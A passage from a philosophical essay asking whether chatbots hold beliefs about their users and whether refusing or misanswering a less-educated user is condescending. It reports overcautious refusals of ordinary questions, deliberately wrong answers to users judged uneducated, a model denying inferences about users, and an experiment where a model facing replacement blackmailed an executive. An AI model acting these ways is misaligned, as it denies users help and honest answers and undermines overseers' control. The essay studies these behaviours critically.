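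Suppose an assistant is asked what colour Greek statues were when they were new, and answers "white" to someone it takes to be uneducated but would answer "painted" to a professor. This cannot be simplification, because "painted" is no harder to understand than "white". In the biography experiment, the model only had to pick one of the options, so there was nothing to simplify. Tutors sometimes teach things that are not quite true, for instance that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, as a step towards a better account. Answering "white" is not such a step, because it is the misconception that a better account would have to replace.

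Protection cannot be the reason either, since the fact that the statues were painted is neither painful nor dangerous to learn. Nor can a wrong answer keep an uneducated user from being misled, because it is certain to mislead him. It also leaves him worse off than a refusal would, since he has no reason to look elsewhere.

A low estimate of Alexei's knowledge or ability would therefore give a well-meaning assistant no reason to answer him wrongly. Other explanations fit better. For example, the model may be imitating badly informed web pages or agreeing with what he probably believes, and neither requires a competence judgment. So wrong answers are weaker evidence for step 4 than open refusals are, even though they may do the most harm. The assistant might also, out of contempt, take less trouble over someone who will not notice the difference, which would combine a low ability estimate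 with a ranking. An experiment that records only the option a model picked can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

### Judging one person from facts about a group

Whatever the model estimates about Alexei, he might object that it drew the estimate from facts about people like him. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is the best-known account of one such wrong. In her terms, a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer believes him less than he deserves, and the deficit is an injustice when it is caused by prejudice about his social identity. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black.

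Fricker's account fits the village refusal only loosely, because Alexei was asking a question rather than making a claim. The philosopher Christopher Hookway has since argued that people can suffer a similar injustice when others do not take their questions seriously, which fits the refusal better. Fricker's original idea is more applicable when a chatbot discounts what users say about themselves. In the experiments with stereotyped conversations, for example, some models' estimates drifted back to a group that the user had already ruled out.

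Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, is concerned with autonomy and does not ask people to stop generalising. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes two conditions from his account. The first is that when we judge someone, we must give reasonable weight to relevant and available evidence of how that person has chosen to shape their life. The second is that if the judgment is about their choices, we must not disparage their capacity to make them. Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a woman at a party. Someone can expect her to pick up a baby because women often like babies and still treat this as her choice, but not if they think that biology compels her.

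Alexei's biography contains the kind of evidence the first condition requires. He repairs old cars, so he can probably follow a technical explanation, and he asked the question, which suggests he wants to learn. He did not choose to grow up where there was little schooling. A refusal based only on his village and schooling ignores what he has done with his life.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a simpler test, which Beeghly also discusses. It requires our treatment of a person to draw on all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Chatbots have little excuse for failing this test, since they can easily ask a question. But Beeghly objects that the test excuses some people it shouldn't. She imagines a bigot, raised in a closed sect, who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks the worst of them. Even if he has no better information reasonably available, his thought is still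 wrong. The same objection would apply to a model whose training text contained little about villagers except jokes at their expense.

These accounts mostly blame the person judging for handling evidence badly. Rima Basu, however, argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. She thinks a waiter who assumes from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly wrongs the diner, even if the assumption turns out to be true. Because past injustice can produce statistics that seem to justify such beliefs, she concludes that beliefs about people must meet moral as well as evidential standards. On her view, Alexei might have a complaint about a low estimate that never affected an answer.

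The natural reply is that an accurate estimate, held tentatively and open to correction, wrongs nobody. Beeghly defends something like this with the case of Barbara Gittings, a gay rights campaigner photographed on a picket line in 1966. An onlooker who tentatively guesses from her short hair and her cause that she is a lesbian seems to do nothing wrong. The guess was correct, and Gittings wanted people to make it. Similarly, it is hard to see how a doctor could wrong a patient by guessing that he doesn't know the word "idiopathic" and explaining it, since most good teaching relies on guesses of this kind.

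This reply is convincing for group facts and knowledge estimates. It is weaker for an ability estimate based on someone's schooling, because people can lack schooling for reasons unrelated to ability. It fails for a ranking because, as Beeghly argues, a person who judges someone to be "less than" others based on a demeaning stereotype has already done something wrong, even if they would change their mind later.

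The reply also applies only to estimates that are accurate and open to correction, and models' estimates often fall short on both. When Kimi K2.6 guessed the education of real users from their conversations, it did no better than chance. And a user can correct an estimate only if he knows about it. A tutor's pupil can say that the example was too easy, and the pharmacist's customer can protest, but Alexei, told that the statues were white, has no reason to suspect that the answer had anything to do with him.

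## Whether the model believes what it has inferred about the user

A model can represent an opinion that it does not hold, such as a snobbish aunt's view of her servants in a novel it is continuing. Step 5 of the argument, however, is that a model does believe its estimate of its user.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between the concepts active in a model, the propositions it represents, and its attitudes to those propositions. The concepts "user", "follow" and "explanation" could be part of the proposition that Alexei can follow an explanation or the proposition that he can't. The model could also believe either proposition, merely suppose it, or have it as a goal. An ordinary probe detects only a concept. Chalmers describes newer probes that also detect which concepts belong together, for instance that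 Greg is the one who lives in Italy. If an ordinary probe finds "little schooling" in the activations while a model reads Alexei's message, we still don't know whether the model has connected the concept with Alexei, or whether it believes that he has had little schooling.

Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs from active ones, which he calls judgments. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France but is not judging anything. He suggests that a neural network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its judgments in its activations. Since the weights are the same for every user, they could hold at most a general view of people like Alexei. Any belief about Alexei himself would be a judgment, which the model would have to make again in each conversation.

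### Attitudes without feelings

We can ask whether a model has an attitude such as belief without asking whether it is conscious. A functional attitude is a state that counts as an attitude because of its causes and effects, whether or not anything is felt. If evidence that a person has difficulty with technical language produced a state in a model, and that state made the model avoid such language with that person, the state would have much of the functional role of a belief.

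Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the activations to find a direction for each one. They then steered an early version of the model in a test where it played an AI system that is about to be replaced and discovers an executive's affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering and in 72% when steered towards "desperate". The researchers call such states functional emotions and say they do not imply any feeling.

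Their list of emotions includes "contemptuous", "disdainful" and "scornful", which would be relevant to condescension, but nobody appears to have checked whether these directions become active in response to users like Alexei. In one conversation where a user wrote confused technical jargon, the "afraid" direction was active while Claude considered whether the user's thinking was disordered, and the "loving" direction became active when Claude planned a patient reply. The emotion directions mostly tracked whatever was relevant to the next few words, and the team found no lasting emotional state.

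Critics think the word "emotion" goes too far. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that the evidence is for emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Claude's states with what emotions do in living things. A similar objection applies to user models. A state that encodes the concept of an uneducated person and affects the answer may still lack much of what makes something a belief, though how much depends on what a belief is.

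### An inner state with the right content and use

On a representational account, believing something means having an inner state that represents it and has the right effects. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes its version from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In that version, beliefs must be states that can be true or false, that cause things to happen, and that largely fit common-sense generalisations about belief and desire.

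Even representation requires more than correlation. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that an inner state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. He gives the example of someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk, and so doesn't use the information it carries about the streets. He argues that language models have some states that meet these conditions, but leaves open whether any of them are beliefs.

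*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four further criteria for calling a representation belief-like. All four are matters of degree. The table compares them with the closest results on user models.

| Criterion | What it requires | Closest evidence about users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true on questions the model should get right | Kimi K2.6 did better than always naming the commonest group for English proficiency, but not for education |
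| Coherence | No contradictions, and the same answer however someone words the question | Models' answers about intent were stable, but their answers overall agreed little more than coin tosses would |
| Uniformity | The same internal code across different subjects | Probes trained on stated facts did badly on natural conversations |
| Use | Effects on the output that suit a belief | Steering towards higher socioeconomic status produced more expensive suggestions |

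A single criterion is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added sentences containing "not". The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences, much as a probe for education might learn to recognise long sentences instead.

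The accuracy criterion does not require accuracy on every subject. To work out what a speaker of an unknown language believes, we would start with something easy, such as whether it is raining, not with quantum computing. An ordinary chat may contain no clue to a user's education, so Kimi's poor guesses about education are weak evidence that it has no beliefs about users.

The use criterion is stricter because it requires more than an effect on the output. Believing that a traveller is short of money is a reason to recommend a cheap flight, but not to deny that direct flights exist. Llama-2-Chat denied this when researchers steered its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to "low". That effect looks more like an association between poverty and inconvenience than a belief about what the traveller can afford. The more expensive suggestions for apparently richer users fit a belief better.

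Herrmann and Levinstein reject the objection that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. They argue that it confuses what a system was trained to do with how the system does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track who its users are because this helps it predict text. This argument shows only that beliefs are possible, and they accept that current models may turn out to have none.

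### Patterns of behaviour

Dispositional accounts place less weight on the believer's internal structure. On these accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on most versions also to think, in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes a proposition tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true, so the same belief leads people with different desires to act differently. A teacher who thinks that Alexei can't follow legal language will avoid it, while a swindler who thinks the same may use as much of it as possible.

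Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing the belief to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard this as close to the dispositional account, since in both cases an observer could in principle establish the belief without looking inside the system. Eric Schwitzgebel holds a third view, which counts conscious experiences among the relevant dispositions, so a system with the right behaviour but no experience could be at most a borderline believer.

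Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that some AI systems have beliefs on most of these accounts, but they mean language agents, which combine a language model with written memories and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions. The program stored the character's observations and goals as English sentences and fed them back into the language model. These sentences can be true or false, they affect what the character does, and an observer would struggle to explain its day without mentioning the party.

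A language model on its own has no such file, but a chatbot with a memory does. If its notes contain the sentence "The user left school early" and it consults them before answering, then by the same reasoning it has a belief about Alexei. That belief would be about his background, and he supplied the information himself. A note such as "The user struggles with technical terms" would come much closer to a belief about his competence. It would also be easier to find than anything in the activations, because a person could read it.

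### Sixteen questions and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They reasoned that if a model has a belief, an observer who knows how strong that belief is should be able to predict many different things the model does.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, each case was a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, each case was a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

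Each model responded to every case in 16 ways. It stated a probability, gave a rating on a five-point scale and chose a range of probabilities. The other 13 responses were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One prompt left the standard for the decision open. Four stated a minimum probability for saying yes, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse one mistake would be than the other. These last twelve prompts formed matching sets. For example, a model should make the same decision when told

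- to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of the disease;
- to accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not;
- to treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test.

The researchers then tried to account for all 16 responses to a case with a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

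*log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·log(z / (1 − z))*

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes. They estimated *α* and *β* for each prompt from a large set of cases, and required *β* to be positive so that a stronger belief always made a yes more likely. The two values determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply it does so. Suppose that the switch comes at *z* = 1/3. If *β* is 1, the model says yes 40% of the time when *z* is 0.25 and 67% of the time when *z* is 0.5. If *β* is 5, the figures are 12% and 97%, so the model is nearly following a rule.

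On new cases, the researchers calculated *z* from the three reports of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then calculated it from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Weak models were much less predictable, and across the nine models predictability broadly rose with general ability.

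The formula was simple and also worked in new settings, which matters because a formula with enough free parameters could fit almost anything. When fitted to two domains, it still predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third. It also predicted decisions about bets when fitted only to stated thresholds and costs. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

For the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent. Their probability threshold for accepting a bet was often higher than their threshold for an equivalent decision worded differently. This rarely happened with the strongest model.

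A model's belief could also change with its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason through the same case several separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A chatbot could therefore form different beliefs about two people who send it identical messages, because it reasoned differently about each.

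Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle what a belief is, and they say a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. Their tasks were also narrow. Each involved a single decision about a yes-or-no question, and the prompts named the thing in doubt. The kidney profiles described patients, sometimes including their level of education, but the patient was never the user.

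### How to test for beliefs about users

Their method could be adapted to the proposition "this user can follow a technical explanation". Researchers could take 500 real conversations, each ending with a question that has both a technical and a simple answer, such as how a vaccine works. In separate runs, the model would estimate the probability that the user could follow the technical answer, and choose which answer to give under instructions that weigh the two possible mistakes differently. If the instructions said that needless simplification was twice as bad as an explanation the user couldn't follow, the model should choose the technical answer whenever its estimate was above one in three.

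The most important run would contain no instruction about the user. The model would answer the question, and readers who had not seen its other responses would rate how technical, complete and forthcoming the answer was. If the hidden number predicted these ratings, attributing a belief to the model would help explain how it treats users. If the number predicted only the model's responses to questions about the user, the model could form an estimate on request but might not use it. The informal test with salaries suggests this can happen, since Gemini's estimates of two users' incomes differed far more than its salary suggestions did.

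The test would also need a wording baseline, to check whether the length and grammar of the messages predict the answers as well as the hidden number does. The researchers would have to run the model without written reasoning, since reasoning about the user could create a belief the model would not otherwise have. They should also ask separately whether the user already knows the subject. One hidden number was enough for kidney disease or werewolves, but here a model that distinguished knowledge from ability should need two, because it would represent a retired judge with no chemistry as knowing little but able to understand a lot. If one number were still enough, the model would probably have only a general impression of how sophisticated the user is.

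None of this requires knowing what the users can understand, because a false belief can explain behaviour as well as a true one. To find out whether the model was right, the researchers would have to give people the technical explanation and test them on it. That would also be the fairest way to find out whether someone like Alexei can understand it.

### Reasons for doubt

A multiple-choice question may prompt a model to form an estimate of the user that it did not already have. Similarly, a passer-by whom a pollster asks to guess a stranger's schooling will probably guess, even if she had no view before. The "beliefs" that Holmov and colleagues report came from multiple-choice questions, and when Cao and Huang let GPT-4o answer "unknown" about a user's expertise, it did so for most of the school science questions. Offering that option is one remedy, but a better one is to use tasks that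 depend on the estimate without asking for it, as Choi and colleagues did with obituaries. Consistent responses to 16 prompts are also some evidence that the answers are not arbitrary guesses, but a capable model could work out the same answer from scratch each time.

Whether it matters that an estimate of the user appears only when someone asks for it depends on the account of belief. A dispositionalist can still count the estimate as a belief, since people believe many things they have never considered, such as that their street has fewer than a thousand lamp posts. But the timing matters a great deal for the charge of condescension, because an estimate that the model forms only in reply to a researcher can't explain a bad answer it gave when nobody was asking.

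A model may also deny having any view of a user when its activations encode one. *Reading Between the Prompts* found that models asked directly about a user's race or gender almost never named the group that probes detected. This isn't strong evidence against a belief, because models often report their own states unreliably. Chalmers notes that even a model's written reasoning can misstate why it gave an answer. Developers may also have trained models not to guess at people's race. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and uses their race or gender in its recommendations, but justifies them on other grounds. In such a case, we would trust the internal evidence over the denial, much as we would think a manager who never promotes a woman is prejudiced even if the manager sincerely denies it.

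The instability of the results across cues is harder to explain away. Some instability is reasonable, because a user who states her age has given better evidence than one who mentions her knees, and the coherence criterion requires the same belief only when the content is the same. But two cues to the same ethnicity sometimes moved the answers in opposite directions, which a difference in the strength of the evidence would not explain. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this with what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly doesn't.

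A thermostat represents the temperature and responds to it. If that were enough for belief, it would mean little to say that a chatbot has beliefs about its users. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has representations and goals of a sort. He calls these "generalized propositional attitudes", a category that does not require a mind. Dennett sets a stricter test. He allows talk of beliefs only when it explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of equipment would. A thermostat fails this test because a description of its switch is simpler and explains its behavior just as well.

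The simpler explanation for an apparent belief about the user is that certain words in the prompt lead directly to certain words in the reply. That explanation is enough if Alexei's short sentences get short sentences back and nothing else changes. It would become useful to speak of belief if one estimate of him had many effects that made sense together. A model that believed he couldn't follow a technical explanation might choose an everyday example, check whether he had understood, recommend an introductory book and decline to bet that he would pass a chemistry test. It should also stop doing these things once he showed that he could follow.

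### What each account allows

The case for treating user models as beliefs is strongest on the representational account. Some open-weight models have internal states that respond to evidence of a user's gender or socioeconomic status. When researchers alter these states, the models' answers change, sometimes as they would if a belief about the user had changed. These states can fairly be called belief-like judgments, limited to a single conversation. The evidence for education is weaker because wording could explain more of it. There is very little evidence for competence, since nobody has shown that a model's label for the complexity of a user's reasoning affects the help the user gets.

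On the dispositional account, the same models are in-between cases of belief. They treat users as members of a group in some tasks, ignore their estimate of the user's group in others, and deny having any view when asked. A chatbot that keeps written notes about its users and acts on them is a better candidate for having beliefs about them, regardless of what the notes contain. The known dispositions related to Alexei's competence are some refusals and a patronising tone. These could come from a belief that he wouldn't understand, but we would also expect a model with that belief to try a simpler explanation.

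An interpretationist can say that the most capable models have beliefs about the things they are asked to decide, and users are probably no exception. But the models that passed Smolin and Wilder's test don't have a record of refusing people like Alexei. Claude 3 Opus does, and it was not among the nine. A low view of uneducated people would also be a poor predictor of its behavior, because it refused less educated Americans no more often than users with no biography. An interpretationist could add that Claude doubted only uneducated foreigners, but suspicion of foreign users or a learned association with them would fit the refusals about as well.

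## What condescension is and whether these inferences meet the definition

Step 6 of the argument is that a model would be condescending if it believed Alexei couldn't follow a technical explanation and refused to answer him for that reason. But a doctor who believes the same about a patient and draws him a diagram isn't condescending, so condescension must involve more than a low estimate of someone's ability. It might also require ranking oneself above the other person, denying them the standing they are due, or having a manner that shows either of these.

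### Four people who might be condescending

A violin teacher hears a new pupil play and concludes, correctly, that he isn't ready for the piece he has chosen. She tells him so and suggests an easier one to start with. She has a low estimate of his playing and knows she plays far better, but she isn't condescending, because she takes his wish to learn the piece seriously and doesn't think her skill makes her more important than he is.

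A nurse looks after a retired engineer of 84. She is fond of him, calls him "sweetheart", asks whether "we" have taken our tablets, and discusses his treatment with his daughter in front of him. She would be shocked to hear that she looked down on him, but most people would call her patronising. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, cite similar complaints from disabled adults that people speak to them in a slow, high, reassuring voice, or ignore them and talk to their carers. The nurse couldn't defend herself by showing that the engineer really does muddle his tablets. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, points out that we can be condescending even when we help someone who definitely can't choose for himself.

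A housing official might believe that people from the local estate are his inferiors but hide it, explain the forms patiently and give every applicant what they are entitled to. His attitude would be condescending, but the applicants would find nothing in his behaviour to complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) gives a similar example of a teenager who disdains adults but is respectful to her friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car.

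Someone can have a condescending manner without condescending to anyone. When an actor playing a snob sneers at an actor playing his valet, he isn't condescending to his colleague, because both of them know it is a play. If he used the same voice on a waiter after the show, the waiter would have reason to complain, whatever the actor really thought of waiters.

| Person | Low estimate of ability | Ranks self above the other | Denies due standing | Manner |
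|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | Only in skill | No | Respectful |
| Nurse | Perhaps | Not knowingly | Yes | Condescending |
| Official | Perhaps | Yes | In thought only | Respectful |
| Actor on stage | No | No | No | Condescending, as part of the play |

A low estimate of ability isn't even necessary. A duke who tells a brilliant physicist how pleased she must be to see the inside of a great house is condescending to her without doubting her mind. What the duke, the nurse and the official have in common is that they deny someone due standing. The official does this only in his thoughts, while the nurse does it in her conduct, perhaps without any corresponding thought. We call both of them condescending, so the word needs two definitions:

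- **The attitude reading:** X is condescending towards Y if X ranks itself above Y and is therefore disposed to give Y less than the standing Y is due.
- **The treatment reading:** an act is condescending towards Y if it is addressed to Y in earnest and treats Y as less able or lower in standing than it should, in a way that conveys that whoever is acting stands above Y.

The official is condescending if condescension is an attitude, but not if it is a way of treating people. The nurse is condescending if it is a way of treating people. Whether she also has a condescending attitude depends on whether people can rank themselves above others without knowing it.

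### Respect for merit and respect for standing

Both definitions depend on the standing someone is due, and Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect helps explain that standing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, appraisal respect is thinking highly of someone. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it or lose it. Recognition respect is giving proper weight to some fact about someone when deciding what to do. When that fact is simply that someone is a person, most philosophers think we owe this respect to everyone equally.

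Darwall's appraisal respect concerns people's character more than their skill, but others use a broader notion that also covers, for example, respect for someone's scholarship. In this broader sense, the violin teacher has little respect for her pupil's playing, but she still owes him just as much recognition. The nurse, by contrast, may admire the engineer for his long career and good humour, but she doesn't recognise him as an adult who is in charge of his own affairs.

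Recognition respect requires a chatbot to treat Alexei's question as one that an adult may reasonably ask, and to let him decide what to do with the answer. It doesn't require the chatbot to think he knows any biology, or to give everyone the same answer. Some philosophers think it is more respectful to treat people differently when their needs differ, and a plainer explanation could be an example of this.

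The distinction also explains why an insult can be true. Cornell's example is a stranger who tells you that you dress badly. You may agree with him and still object, since your clothes are none of his business. Similarly, a chatbot that told Alexei he would struggle with the terminology might be right, but he could still object if it used this as a reason not to try.

### Contempt and rudeness

Contempt is a different way of looking down on people. In *Contempt as a Moral Attitude*, Mason (2003) takes her main example from Jean-Luc Godard's film *Le mépris*. Camille comes to believe that her husband, Paul, has encouraged a rich film producer's interest in her to help his own career. She decides that he is "not a man" and can hardly bear to be near him.

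On Mason's account, contempt for someone means regarding him as low in worth as a person because he falls short of an ideal one endorses. It is usually directed at the whole person rather than at something he did. Someone who complains about her flatmate's sloppiness may only resent it, but if she complains about "that slob", she is probably contemptuous. Contempt also includes aversion, which can show in a refusal to shake hands. The nurse does not regard the engineer as low in worth and would happily hold the engineer's hand.

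Mason adds that people can feel contempt for someone without thinking they are better than that person, since otherwise self-contempt would be impossible. Condescension requires that comparison, so people can't condescend to themselves.

Contempt also differs from condescension in that it involves blaming people for falling short of a standard, whereas someone who condescends often assumes that they could never meet it. Mason counts contempt among what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, which we have towards people whom we hold responsible for how they treat others. Camille despises Paul because he should have behaved better. Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes with an "objective" attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage or treat. The nurse's manner is closer to the objective attitude, since she expects the engineer only to swallow his tablets.

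Claude's mockery of Alexei's accent is closer to contempt than to condescension, if it expresses any attitude at all. Claude's village refusal is gentle and protective, so condescension is the better description.

Condescension also differs from rudeness, which is a failure of manners. A surgeon who snaps "Clamp, now!" at a colleague is rude but treats her as an expert. Politeness can make condescension harder to object to. Disabled adults complain, for example, about high praise for ordinary achievements, but someone who objects to praise can easily look ungrateful.

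### Whether paternalism rests on a low view of people

Paternalism and condescension can occur separately, but two influential accounts closely link them. If either account is right, showing that the village refusal was paternalistic would come close to showing that it was condescending.

Seana Shiffrin's account has four parts. In Cornell's quotation of it, A's behaviour towards B is paternalistic if it

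- aims to affect B, or matters that B is entitled to control;
- substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's;
- concerns B's own interests, or matters legitimately within B's control;
- rests on A's view that A's judgment or agency is, or is likely to be, in some respect superior to B's.

A can act paternalistically without trying to benefit B. In Shiffrin's example, a person takes over someone else's question in an academic discussion because she wants it put properly. Shiffrin's last condition is that A acts because she regards her own judgment as superior to B's, and she thinks this motive makes paternalism "a special sort of insult". The village refusal appears to fit the rest of the definition. Alexei could have decided for himself whether a doubtful answer was better than none, and the model's refusal took that decision away from him. But to meet the last condition, the model would also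 need to regard its own judgment as superior to his.

Cornell agrees that paternalism is insulting but denies that the insult depends on the motive. He imagines a park ranger who puts up a sign banning climbing on some rocks to protect delicate lichens. She never thinks about climbers, but the ban closes a difficult ledge where there have been accidents, and the climbers call it paternalistic. In another case, a father gives his adult daughter a business suit, expecting her to like it, though she doesn't want to work in an office. Cornell thinks both acts are paternalistic by accident, and that explaining the real motive wouldn't necessarily remove the wrong.

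The ranger is not a very convincing example, because most climbers would surely drop the charge once they heard about the lichens. The father is a better example, because his daughter could accept that he meant well and still be hurt that he had paid so little attention to the life she had chosen. If so, people can insult each other in this way through inattention, without thinking themselves superior.

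According to *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner, 2024), Jonathan Quong holds that paternalists act on a negative judgment of someone's rationality, willpower or emotional control. In his view, this diminishes an adult's moral status as a free and equal citizen because it treats them as unable to pursue their own good. Paternalists often also imply that their own judgment is better, which denies that the other person is their equal.

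Turner objects that equal moral status has never depended on equal abilities. Nobody thinks that people must be equally good at choosing a pension to count as equals. Everyone also makes mistakes in using abilities they have, so thinking that someone has chosen badly doesn't mean thinking he is incapable of choosing. And if the evidence supports a negative judgment, it is hard to see why acting on it should be wrong just because it is negative. Turner suggests that the real danger is to people's social status, because others may look down on those the state has marked as needing help. He concludes that governments may act on the judgment that they can do better for people, but must reassure them that they are not seen as inferior.

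This distinction is useful in judging chatbots. A chatbot trained on most of the medical literature can usually help Alexei answer a medical question better than he could alone, and denying this would be false modesty. To show that the chatbot is condescending, we also need evidence of the other attitude, or of conduct that conveys it.

Turner also thinks that general rules are less insulting than individual ones. A seat-belt law, for example, applies to everybody and so implies no judgment about anyone in particular. Quong, by contrast, thinks paternalism is easier to justify when it comes from someone who knows the details of our situation, such as a friend. The village refusal is hard to justify on either view. It singled Alexei out, since other users got an answer, but it was based on his background rather than on detailed knowledge of what he could follow.

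### Whether a model ranks itself above its users

If condescension is an attitude, a model is condescending only if something in it functions as ranking itself above the user. Researchers have found nothing that clearly does, mostly because nobody has looked. They have measured models' estimates of users, such as whether a user's reasoning is simple or sophisticated, but these estimates describe only the user and don't compare the user with the model. A violin teacher also has a view of how simple her pupil's playing is, and that view alone doesn't make her condescending.

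A model may well encode that it has more knowledge of biology than Alexei does, but that would be a comparison of knowledge, like the teacher's comparison of skill. The same would be true of almost every user, including professors in other fields. A ranking would be condescending only if it concerned whose questions, objections and choices matter.

It is also unclear what the model would be comparing. Turner argues that Quong's charge of claiming superiority doesn't apply to the state as an abstract body, because such a body can't be compared with a citizen in this way. It has no appetite for sugary drinks, so it can't be better than us at resisting them. A language model never went to school or managed a household either, so it is hard to see how it could think it had managed its own life better than Alexei has managed his. But models learn from the writing of people who do make such comparisons,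 and a model might copy how those people treat others without making the comparison itself.

Three kinds of experiment could test whether a model ranks users. In one, users would correct the chatbot on a subject they know well. Alexei, who repairs old cars, could tell it that it had misdescribed a carburettor, and a law professor who had never worked on a car could make the same correction in the same words. A model that was only estimating users' knowledge should give Alexei's correction more weight. If it gave his less, and the same pattern appeared with other users and subjects, it would be discounting some people's word for reasons unrelated to what they know.

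Another test would look for condescension hidden by politeness, like that of an official who reveals his low opinion of an applicant only after the applicant has left. After a courteous conversation with Alexei, the model could write a note about him to a colleague, or decide which of several users should get the last appointment with a human adviser. If it described him as a nuisance, or kept putting him last when his need was just as great, its politeness would resemble the official's. Transluce's researchers used a similar method when they asked a model to write a user's obituary to see what it assumed about the user's gender.

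The most direct evidence that a model ranks itself above the user would come from its activations. Bogdan and Lindsey found that one open-weight model tracks the traits of the user and the assistant the same way it tracks those of characters in a story. Researchers might therefore be able to read a trait such as importance or authority for both parties and measure the gap. They could then raise only the assistant's value. If the replies became more patronising, the comparison would be part of the cause. If the replies changed only when researchers lowered the user's value, the model would have a low view of the user but wouldn't be ranking itself above them. As with any steering experiment, researchers would have to check that they weren't just making patronising words more likely.

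Anthropic's directions for "contemptuous" and "disdainful" would be easier to test because they already exist. But Mason's account suggests that they might not detect the kind of condescension in the village refusal. The nurse feels warmly towards the engineer, and whatever corresponds to feeling in a chatbot that withholds answers to protect people could be warm too.

### Condescension without an inner attitude

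The treatment reading requires none of these experiments. Alberts and colleagues argue for a similar reading. They object that developers judge a chatbot's output by whether it is helpful, honest and harmless, and neglect how the chatbot treats the user. They argue that how a user feels treated matters morally in itself, whether or not the system can intend offence.

Their evidence is that people apply social expectations to machines even when they know better. In early experiments, people rated a computer's performance more highly in its presence, as if to spare its feelings. People who felt a self-checkout machine had shamed them in public knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to, but still called the machine rude.

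Alberts and colleagues propose that conversational systems have three duties, to affirm a user's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. To affirm competence, they say, a system should treat users as capable equals while adjusting to their abilities, knowledge and experience. They classify condescension as a covert harm, one that can look neutral or even kind, and give unnecessary help as an example.

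Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues had already reached a similar position on household devices in *Respectful Things* (2018). They distinguish having respect for someone from showing it. A device may be able only to show respect, but they see no functional difference in the resulting behaviour. But they also observe that nobody feels betrayed by an alarm clock that fails to ring. If a chatbot is more like an alarm clock than a person, a user who feels belittled by it may be mistaken, however natural the feeling is.

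The treatment reading therefore needs a better basis than users' feelings. Otherwise, any explanation would count as condescending if an easily offended user heard it that way, and the nurse would not count as condescending to any patient who had grown used to her. Speakers of different varieties of English illustrated the problem when they rated the same set of replies as both more condescending and more respectful.

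Cornell offers a more objective basis, arguing that what an act expresses depends on the justifications available for it, whatever the actor's real motive. If Sally doesn't return a call, her silence may seem to mean that she isn't interested. Once we learn that she was having her wisdom teeth out, it no longer means that, even if she really wasn't interested. We can apply this to a chatbot's reply by asking what reasons someone could give the user for it. If every reason that makes sense of the reply belittles him, the reply is condescending.

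Computer scientists who build software to detect patronising language also judge it by the text. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, use a definition from an earlier research competition, in which such language "reveals a superior attitude towards others" and is "often unconscious". The word "reveals" implies that the writer has the attitude, but the people who labelled the examples saw only the text, so in practice they judged what it conveyed.

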